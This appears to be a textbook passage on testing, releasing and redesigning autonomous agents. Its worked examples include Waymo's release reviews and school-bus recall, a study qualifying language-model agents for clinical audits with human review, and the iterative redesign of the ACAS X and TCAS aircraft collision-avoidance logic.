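Developers can first test an agent by **silent running**, or shadow mode. The agent receives live inputs and the developers record what it would have done, while a person or the existing system stays in charge. This can expose faulty inputs, badly timed alerts and disagreements with the existing system, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. For example, if a driving agent would have braked but the human driver didn't, the data that follows comes from a car that hasn't slowed down.

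In supervised operation, the agent acts and a person can take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had covered over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The agent's actions now have real consequences, but a takeover ends the run at its most informative point. Developers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the simulator's errors can then affect the result. Supervisors who rarely have to step in may also stop paying attention.

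In a limited release, the agent works without a supervisor, but only in a few places or with few copies running. This stage also tests the support staff and customers' behaviour, and can reveal faults that only appear when no supervisor is present. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the developer needs to run the agent for about three times the average distance or time between occurrences of that fault.

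Before a stage begins, developers should write the rule for moving to the next one, which might require three million miles without a serious failure. The rule for moving back should require much less evidence, because returning to an earlier version usually does little harm, whereas waiting for statistical proof that the new one is dangerous means waiting for more people to get hurt. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) puts the burden of proof on moving forward. If Waymo has not established that it is ready for a new step, it delays the step and works on the critical issues.

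A trial can also harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, as the cybersecurity tests that reached real companies did in 2026.

### The safety case

Someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough to deploy the system. A **safety case** is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Its writers split the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one.

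For a collision avoidance system, the main claim might be that replacing TCAS with the new system will not raise the risk of collision in US airspace. That could rest on four smaller claims:

- The new logic has a lower risk ratio than TCAS in simulation.
- The simulated encounters resemble real ones.
- Real pilots respond about as fast as the simulated pilots.
- Each manufacturer's unit gives the advisories that the standard prescribes.

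The first claim rests on millions of simulated encounters, but it provides little support for deployment if the second or third claim is false. Laying out the argument makes that dependence visible, so a reviewer can ask for more flight data instead of more simulation. It also shows how doubts add up across claims. If a case needs five claims to hold and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 25% if they are not.

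The writers also have to say what "acceptably safe" means. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two tests. The first, a positive risk balance, requires the automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The second, known by its French initials GAMAB, compares a new system with existing or previous ones, much as ACAS X had to match TCAS. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both the EU and UN rules it examines use human driving performance as the baseline.

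To estimate the risk, analysts multiply how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash in it and by the harm such a crash does, then add up the results for all scenarios. A vehicle can have a much lower total risk than human drivers and still be riskier than they are in one scenario.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the driverless-car industry has no agreed way of showing that a vehicle meets it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo staff, describes the company's own method, which is to review each release against twelve criteria.

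One criterion concerns conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out. Waymo simulates the new software in these conflicts and compares it with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the danger. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company picks scenarios for the area and conditions in which it wants to operate, then adds up the simulated collisions and serious injuries.

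Another criterion compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of near misses. Further criteria include cybersecurity, obeying the rules of the road, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and "impeded progress", which covers improper stops and delays to other vehicles.

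Waymo doesn't combine the results into one score, because Favarò and colleagues think such different risks can't yet be added up in a fully quantitative way. People therefore have to weigh the results together. The safety case is a separate argument that the review process is sound, and reviewers then use that process to judge each release.

Weighing the results together is sensible when they have no common scale, but a company that wants to launch could judge them too optimistically. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can't work out from their paper how narrowly a release passed.

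### The crash record

Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
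| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The reductions had been similar after 170 million miles, at 92%, 83% and 82%. The figure for serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

The benchmark involves some judgement. An estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169.

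These corrections are too small to explain away the overall result, but the result has limits. Analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The distance driven is still slightly short of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show with confidence that the cars match the national death rate. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so a good average doesn't guarantee that the latest version is safe.

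### A fault around school buses

Waymo's pre-release reviews seem to have been right about injuries on average, but they let through a fault in how the cars responded to school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved on. The change made the existing feature dangerous in a situation where obeying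 traffic rules conflicted with not holding up other vehicles, two aims that Waymo's criteria assess separately.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee approved a fix, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

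Those numbers give a rough estimate of how much ordinary driving it would have taken to find the fault. The citations came over about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week according to NHTSA, which is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a limited release of 100,000 miles would have had an 8% chance of producing a citation, and a 95% chance would have taken about 3.6 million miles. Close monitoring could have found the fault sooner, because not every violation led to a citation. A test aimed at stopped school buses could have found it with far less driving, but only if it reproduced the circumstances that triggered the wrong calculation.

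In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

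At least one of the later incidents involved human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Retesting only the software could not have caught the assistant's error, because the assistant was also part of the system.

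### Qualifying an agent for office work

Companies that deploy language-model agents also tend to keep human reviewers available, so they need to know how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for determining this and tests it on 16 agents and 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury after a scan.

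Each agent states how confident it is in its answer. If the confidence is above a threshold, the company accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right.

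The researchers used 375 cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review while keeping R five percentage points above the 76% target. They then applied it unchanged to the other 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on R was at least 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy with no review, first 375 cases | Share reviewed | Estimated R | Lower bound | Qualified? |
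|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. GLM-5.2 would have passed on its estimate alone, but its lower bound fell short. Better reviewers couldn't have changed that result because they would have seen so few cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

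Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, if Gemini 3.1 Pro counts, but the clinicians did not review the cases, so all these results depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that they would get 90% right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got only 68% right, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna would qualify only if they got at least 89% right. Reviewers may well do worse than that, since they receive the cases that the agent found hardest. Even simple questions can be answered incorrectly, as the remote assistant in Michigan did with a yes-or-no question.

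An agent can also meet a 76% target while giving a wrong answer in almost a quarter of audits. Raising the target to 85% would mean reviewing more than 90% of cases with any of the agents, leaving little reason to use one. Each bound applies to one agent chosen in advance. If a buyer tested 16 agents that all fell just short of the target, and their errors were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed by luck.

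A company that changes the threshold after seeing the second set of results needs fresh cases to test the new threshold. If it changes the agent, the tools or the kind of cases, it has to run the agent again. If it only changes the target or the assumed quality of review, it can recalculate from the existing records.

### What governments ask for before release

Aviation authorities approve collision avoidance equipment before airlines can use it. The EU also requires approval for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator investigates when it suspects a defect, as it did with Waymo.

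For language models, the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get a licence before release. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but its government asks developers for early access to new models so that it can test them. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to this in 2024.

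Both governments mainly test for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model can pass those tests and still be too unreliable for clinical audits, so a hospital that wants to use it for them has to run its own tests.

### Should remaining uncertainty delay release?

The people who decide whether to release an agent are often not the ones who would be harmed if it failed. Waymo's committees decided when its cars were fit to drive near schools, and the children crossing the road had no say. Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, but the incidents in January suggest that it was too confident.

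The argument against suspending the service is that doing so could also hurt people. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, passengers who switched to human drivers would be in more injury crashes, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. But those figures are averages over all driving, and Waymo could have paused service near schools at pick-up times while continuing everywhere else.

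A limited release can settle part of the dispute, as an example with invented odds shows. Suppose a new driving agent would replace 100 million miles of human driving, in which people would have 21 serious crashes. Its makers think there is an 80% chance that it would have 5 and a 20% chance that it would have 42. The expected number of serious crashes is 12.4, so releasing it everywhere looks better than waiting. But running a trial of 10 million miles first would be better still. Even a dangerous agent would have only about two more serious crashes in the trial than human drivers would. If the makers proceed only when the trial has at most one serious crash, a safe agent has a 91% chance of passing and a dangerous one has an 8% chance. A pass lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous from 20% to about 2%.

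This works because crashes happen one at a time and the company can take its cars off the road. It works less well when every copy of an agent could fail on the same day, or when one failure would be catastrophic. A company also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that define it, because others may have copied them. In those cases the first failure may come too late to be a useful warning, so the case for delaying release until the evidence is better is much stronger.

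## Turning a failed test into a new design or a new requirement

The right fix for a failed test depends on what caused the failure. If aircraft collide in simulation because the tracker misestimates the intruder's position, increasing the collision penalty will mostly produce more alerts. Engineers therefore try to find the faulty part before they change anything.

### Finding the cause

If the engineers recorded the random numbers used in a failed run, they can replay it with one part replaced and everything else the same.

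| What the engineers change | Likely fault if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the true state instead of its own estimate | The agent misreads its situation |
| Run the same policy from the same start in the planning model | The planning model is wrong |
| Optimise again by a better method, with the same objective and model | The optimiser stopped at a poor policy |
| Optimise again with different penalties | The objective is wrong |
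| Optimise again with an extra action available | The agent lacks a suitable action |

One replay can mislead when chance plays a large part, so comparing failure rates over many runs is safer. If the failure still occurs with every replacement, the requirement may be impossible to meet. The engineers should also show the run to the people it would affect, because a requirement can rule out behaviour that they would accept.

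In the toy collision problem, the hand-written rule's collision from 200 metres below the intruder is easy to trace to the rule itself. The rule uses perfect information about the state, and the collision happens in the toy's own model, so the cause can't be a sensing error or a wrong model. The optimal policy does much better with the same actions and penalties, so they aren't the cause either.

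Adding a faster climb would not fix the case where the aircraft starts level only ten seconds from the intruder, which every policy fails. A climb of 10 metres per second would cut the time needed to open a 50-metre gap from 13 seconds to 11, which is still longer than the ten seconds available. The designers would have to either make sure that aircraft get their advisories earlier or write an exception into the requirement.

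A failed test is harder to diagnose when the agent has to infer the state of the world from incomplete information. Dixon proposes checking such an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility function separately. The beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to possible hidden states, and they are well calibrated if states given a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time. The validator then compares the forecasts with what happened, the actions with those of a benchmark policy, and the utility function with the organisation's goals.

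Dixon tried this on an agent that managed a portfolio of nine assets. Once a month, a language model used market and economic data to estimate the probabilities of five states of the economy. Other software turned these into forecasts of returns and then into a portfolio. The agent had the best Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to volatility) of the six strategies tested, at 1.68 compared with 1.26 for an equal split between the assets. But it gave "crisis" an average probability of 55%, although 33% of the periods qualified as "crisis", and it gave "AI boom" 7%, although 28% of the periods qualified as "AI boom".

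This agent would have passed a test that measured only its results. Its overly pessimistic beliefs about crises may even have helped its score, since a cautious portfolio is usually less volatile. If so, correcting those beliefs could make the score worse until the designers also adjusted the agent's aversion to risk. Dixon suspects that the "crisis" state combined several kinds of uncertainty, in which case the fix would be to split it into separate states.

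The study is better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about the agent. It covered only 18 decision periods, and Dixon had to label the true states afterwards from market returns. The excess of "crisis" predictions was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Over so short a time, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.8, so the agent's lead may well be luck.

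### Choosing what to change

Once engineers know the cause, they can respond in several ways, including changing the available actions. Katz and colleagues describe how the versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft use lower climb and descent rates than the airliner version and compensate by also advising turns. More actions don't always help, though. Studies found that advising speed changes had little benefit in the short time before a collision.

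The engineers can also change the penalties in the objective, correct the planning model with better data, or improve the optimiser, for instance by using a finer grid or more varied training. Each of these changes produces a new policy, which may behave differently in situations unrelated to the failure.

Revising the requirement takes the least work of any response. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a team that has missed a pass mark can always find reasons why the mark was too strict. It helps to record who asked for the change and why, and to apply the new requirement to all the earlier runs. If the new requirement accepts runs that people rightly rejected, it is too loose.

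If none of these responses works, the remaining options are to not deploy the agent or to deploy it only in conditions where it works. Airline crews have in effect restricted TCAS in this way. It alerts so often during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its manoeuvre advisories there. They then lose the protection those advisories provide, which is one reason the ACAS X programme developed a special version for these approaches.

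### Nine versions of ACAS X in fifteen months

The ACAS X team produced nine versions of the airliner logic in fifteen months to prepare for a flight test in August 2013. For each version, the engineers adjusted the cost function, used dynamic programming to compute a new table, and compared it with TCAS on the same encounters. Holland and colleagues contrast this with version 7.1 of TCAS, which had only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The rules in TCAS interact, so even a small edit can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

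All nine versions of ACAS X were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the early ones would have been hard for crews to use. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive orders to climb or descend. The objective penalized issuing an alert, but it did not penalize alerts more when they required larger changes in vertical rate.

An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute, and the logic can issue an alert to level off or to climb at 1,500. The logic assigns a cost of 1 to a near-collision and 0.010 to any alert. Climbing leaves a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, for an expected cost of 0.011, and levelling off leaves a 0.2% chance, for an expected cost of 0.012, so the logic selects the climb. Raising the cost of an alert would not change this choice, because it would add the same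 amount to both expected costs.

Adding a penalty of 0.001 for every 1,000 feet per minute of change in vertical rate makes the logic choose the level-off. The climb changes the rate by 2,500 feet per minute and the level-off by 1,000, so their totals become 0.0135 and 0.0130. The logic would still order the climb if levelling off left a 1% chance of a near-collision, because the level-off's total would then be 0.021.

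The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a term of this kind. Over the next six versions, the number of alerts stayed low, while milder advisories replaced many of those to climb or descend.

The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. It also decided that a reversal was acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred dangerously after the first alert. In other cases, the team concluded, the logic should have given better advice at the start.

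The first version also ordered 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS, and many of these later turned into reversals. The final version ordered crossings 53% less often than TCAS. Nearly 40% of the TCAS crossing alerts came in encounters where ACAS X gave no alert, often because the aircraft would pass at a safe horizontal distance.

| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48% against 3.60%, or 59% lower |
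| All alerts | 59% or 50% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

Two rows have two figures because the paper by Holland and colleagues is inconsistent. For all alerts, the abstract and summary table give a reduction of 59%, but the main text gives 50%. The breakdown by operator suggests that 59% is correct. Alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If those three groups cover all the data, the overall reduction can't be below 52%.

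The risk ratio figures have a smaller inconsistency. The paper splits the 3.60% for TCAS into 1.62% for induced near-collisions and 1.90% for unresolved ones, which add up to only 3.52%. The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would fit both the total and the 66% improvement the paper reports for unresolved cases. The comparison of 1.48% with 3.60% is unaffected.

Strictly, the final version did not pass, because ACAS X was supposed to match TCAS on every metric and it strengthened its advisories more often. ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the simulations, TCAS weakened such advisories to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X 14 times. Holland and colleagues consider the 6% increase a reasonable tradeoff, as many pilots probably would, but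 they relaxed the requirement after seeing the result.

The team also evaluated every version on the same recorded encounters, which makes the final alert figures slightly too favorable. This bias is probably small compared with the improvements, because there were only nine rounds and more than 100,000 encounters.

### Using a surrogate model to find better settings

Simulating a full set of encounters after every change takes a lot of computation. Engineers can reduce the number of rounds with a **surrogate model**, a quick-to-compute statistical approximation of how the test results depend on the design settings. They fit it to the results for settings they have already simulated and use it to choose which settings to simulate next.

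Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, used one to tune ACAS Xo, the version for parallel runways. The logic has 46 settings. Smith picked eight that seemed relevant, ran a preliminary study of their effects, and kept the five that mattered most. The score to minimise was

0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

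where the nuisance alert rate is the share of harmless encounters in which the system alerts. Smith began with 40 widely spread combinations of settings and simulated 100,000 encounters for each. The surrogate then gave a predicted score ŷ for any untried combination, together with a standard deviation ŝ for the uncertainty in that prediction. If y\* is the best score so far, the **expected improvement** from trying a combination is

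EI = (y\* − ŷ) × Φ(z) + ŝ × φ(z), with z = (y\* − ŷ) / ŝ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and the normal density. Suppose the best score so far is 0.0080. One combination has a predicted score of 0.0079 with an uncertainty of 0.0001, and another has 0.0085 with an uncertainty of 0.0020. The expected improvements are about 0.00011 and 0.00057, so the search tries the second one. Its predicted score is worse, but it has a better chance of a large gain.

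Smith added 80 combinations in this way, updating the surrogate after each. This brought the total to 120 evaluations, compared with the 3,125 needed to try every combination of five values per setting. The 103rd combination scored best. It allowed 2 of the 1,429 near-collisions that would have happened without a system and alerted in 12.9% of harmless encounters. TCAS had 7 near-collisions and alerted in 35.8% of harmless encounters.

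ACAS Xo also outperformed TCAS on encounters that Smith had not used for tuning. In a set without the tuning set's deliberate blunders, 156 near-collisions would have happened with no system, compared with 17 with TCAS and 3 with ACAS Xo. The nuisance rates were 18.1% for TCAS and 4.2% for ACAS Xo.

The winner depended on the weights in the score. Another combination had only one near-collision but lost because of its higher nuisance rate, 15.3%, though a regulator might have preferred it. The difference between one near-collision and two could also be due to chance, so the ranking of the best few combinations means little.

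Smith then restored each setting to its original value, one at a time, to see what each change contributed. Restoring the threshold for slowly converging aircraft removed both remaining near-collisions but raised the nuisance rate to 70.9%. Restoring the limit on how long the logic may keep alerting at close range lowered the nuisance rate slightly, to 10.7%, but raised the near-collisions from 2 to 10. Checks like these help engineers avoid undoing an important repair in a later version.

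For the nine airliner versions, Holland and colleagues mention both manual and automated changes to the costs but don't separate their effects. They planned to automate more of the tuning later.

### Two faults that TCAS showed in service

Simulations and flight tests could not resolve every question about TCAS. Two faults in version 7.0 led to changes after crews had flown with it for years.

The first concerned reversals. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory if the other crew did not follow theirs, but not while the aircraft were manoeuvring vertically at the same altitude. If both descended together at similar rates, the reversal could come too late or not at all. According to *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a report by Europe's air traffic management organisation, EUROCONTROL, simulations predicted this failure in 2000. The failure contributed to an accident over Yaizu,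 Japan, in 2001 and to the Überlingen collision in 2002. Investigators found eight more cases in European airspace within five years.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) recounts that engineers proposed the repair in 2004 in response to the European observations. The revised logic checks whether the aircraft is moving in the advised direction and is better at recognising two aircraft that stay at the same altitude. In either case, it can reverse the advisory earlier. The US standards body did not publish the new standard until 2008, eight years after the simulations had identified the problem.

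The second fault was in the wording. An older version of TCAS told crews who were climbing too fast to "reduce climb", and some understood this as an order to climb. Version 7.0 replaced it with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which left out the direction. Several European airlines found that crews responded the wrong way to nearly 5% of these advisories when the advisory was the first in an encounter.

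In a French case from 2003, an Airbus A320 was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute towards another A320. TCAS issued an advisory to reduce the climb to 1,000 feet per minute, but the crew increased it to more than 6,000. The aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. In a simulation where the crew responded correctly, the climbing aircraft levelled off and the other received no advisory.

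Better training reduced wrong responses but did not eliminate them. Version 7.1 therefore replaced all the "adjust" advisories with "level off, level off". In simulations, Arino, Vallauri and Drévillon found that the change improved the risk ratio in every situation they investigated. Such simulations have to assume how often crews will misunderstand each message, a rate that can only be measured with crews.

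EUROCONTROL first estimated that the two faults together would cause 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or one in Europe every three years. That was 27 times the tolerable rate for equipment faults. Flight International reported an estimate that version 7.1 would lengthen the interval between collisions to 12 years once every aircraft carried it.

These estimates are rough because the events are rare. In 3.4 million flight hours of British and French recordings from 2009, EUROCONTROL found two cases of each fault and lengthened the estimated interval for version 7.0 from 3 to 7.5 years. A count of two is compatible with a true average from about 0.2 to 7. But even under the revised estimate, the rate was about ten times the tolerable one, so the case for the repair did not depend on the exact number.

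The same recordings are a reason to revisit the evaluation model. Crews correctly followed orders to climb or descend in only 55% of cases at lower altitudes and 65% at higher ones. Some responded too weakly or too strongly, and others did nothing or went the wrong way. The simulations behind the ACAS X risk ratio of 1.48% used a standard model of pilot response. If real crews comply less often than that model assumes, ACAS X will prevent fewer near-collisions than the ratio implies.

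### Repairs that move the failure

Replacing "reduce climb" with "adjust vertical speed" removed one misunderstanding and introduced another. Repairs to a learned agent can similarly fix one failure and cause another, which may be harder to notice.

Engineers often repair an agent by retraining it on the failures that testers have found, but this can raise its overall failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in 50% of encounters with a sharply turning intruder, which make up 0.1% of all encounters, and in 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.06%. The engineers retrain it on data in which half the encounters involve sharp turns. Its failure rate falls to 5% in those encounters but rises to 0.06% in the others, because the agent now acts too often as if the intruder will turn. The overall failure rate is now about 0.065%, slightly worse than before, although a test on sharp turns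 would show a tenfold improvement.

Engineers can reduce this problem by weighting each training case by how common it is in operation, and by including plenty of ordinary cases. They should also keep some of the discovered failures out of the retraining data and use them to test the retrained agent. If the agent passes the cases it was retrained on but fails similar ones, it hasn't learned the general lesson.

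Some researchers alternate between training the agent and searching for new failures, but nine rounds of this did not protect the Go program KataGo from a newly trained attacker.

For errors in the planning model, designers can use **robust dynamic programming**. They start with several plausible models instead of one. At each step of the calculation, the method assumes whichever model is worst for the action under consideration, then picks the action with the best worst case. *Policy Validation* gives the update as

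Uₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ minᵢ [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) × Uₖ(s′) ]

Here Uₖ(s) is the estimated value of state s after k rounds of calculation. Rᵢ and Tᵢ are the reward and the transition probabilities under model i, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is the weight on later rewards.

Suppose the designers of the toy system don't know whether an aircraft is agile or sluggish. In some state, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.004 if the aircraft is agile and 0.050 if it is sluggish. Climbing at once has an expected penalty of 0.010 if the aircraft is agile and 0.012 if it is sluggish. A policy optimised only for agile aircraft waits. The robust policy climbs, because the worst-case expected penalty is 0.012 for climbing and 0.050 for waiting.

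The robust policy guards against collisions, but it issues many unnecessary advisories if nearly all aircraft are agile. In this example, waiting has the lower average penalty when fewer than about 14% of aircraft are sluggish. The method can also be more pessimistic than any real aircraft would justify, because the formula can use a different worst-case model for each state and action. It also does not protect against an error that is missing from all the models, such as a crew misunderstanding the advisory.

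### What to test again

Repeating every test after a repair is often too expensive. Which tests the team can safely skip depends on what it changed.

| What changed | What to test again | What the team can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, planning model or optimiser | All of the agent's behaviour | The requirements, the encounter model and the checks on the simulator |
| Wording of an advisory | Crews' responses and every result that depends on them | Tests of the logic alone |
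| Evaluation model | Every rate estimated with it | Real trials of the unchanged agent |
| Pass mark | Nothing, if the old runs recorded the quantity | The recorded runs |

If a team chooses a pass mark to suit the recorded runs, it still needs to test the agent on new runs, for the same reason as with any other choice made after seeing the results.

The first row is strict because dynamic programming works backwards through time. A new penalty for reversals changes the value of states that might lead to a reversal, so it can change the first advisory many seconds earlier. Engineers who look only at reversals would miss this change.

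With a fixed table like that of ACAS X, the team can reuse some simulated runs. If the old and new tables give the same advisory at every step of a recorded run, and the random numbers are the same, the new run will be identical. If the tables differ somewhere in 3,000 of 100,000 runs, the team needs to simulate only those 3,000 again. Far fewer runs can be reused for a retrained neural network whose outputs have all shifted a little, or for a language-model agent that samples its actions.

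Old failures are useful as **regression tests**, which check that a repair has worked and that later changes have not undone it. They are weak evidence about anything else, because the engineers designed the repair with those cases in mind.

A search for failures can also reuse knowledge from earlier searches. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) trained an adversary to make a system fail, then trained new adversaries for later versions of the system. Each new adversary combined the earlier adversaries' estimates of which disturbances work best, and learned how much to rely on each estimate in each situation. It also learned a new estimate from scratch, in case the old ones no longer applied.

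In one experiment, an adversary controlled a pedestrian and searched for failures in a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. For some versions, reusing searches from earlier ones cut the training the adversary needed by more than a factor of ten. In a simple grid world with an improving agent, it cut the training by up to half.

The saving depended on how the experience was reused. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary's network gave a good start, but the resulting adversary often never matched one trained from scratch. When the systems failed in very different ways, the basic method could take longer than starting again. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by letting the new adversary learn how to translate the old estimates to the new system.

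These were small simulated problems, and they show only that knowledge of where to look carries over to a new version, not the finding that an earlier version was safe. If a search guided by old failures finds nothing in the new version, the repair may have worked, or the failures may have moved to places the search now rarely samples. The team should therefore start some searches from scratch, and it still needs random runs to estimate the failure rate.

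### Is redesign only a slower form of optimisation?

Some repeated testing and redesign is optimisation done by people instead of a program, and it can run into the same problems. Smith searched for the settings with the best score in a simulator. Such a search can fit the simulator's errors, so the results on separate encounters matter more than the winning score.

The description doesn't fit changes that come from information outside the score. Until someone on the ACAS X team looked at the encounter with ten reversals, the objective allowed as many reversals as improved the score. Optimisation also couldn't reveal that some crews misunderstand "adjust vertical speed" and climb faster, if the simulated pilots always understand the advisory.

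A larger optimiser could also search over costs, wording and pilot models, but somebody would still have to choose the score used to rank the results. For the search over design settings, Smith tried several weightings, chose 95% and 5%, and checked that choice against a ranking of the results made by hand. If the score chosen for a larger search were wrong, the evidence would again come from people who examined individual runs or used the system.

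A team can look at what changed in each round. If only the settings changed and the score improved, the team has been optimising and should expect the score to be too high. If the round added a cost, a requirement or a kind of pilot that nobody had considered, the score may well get worse, because the test has become harder.
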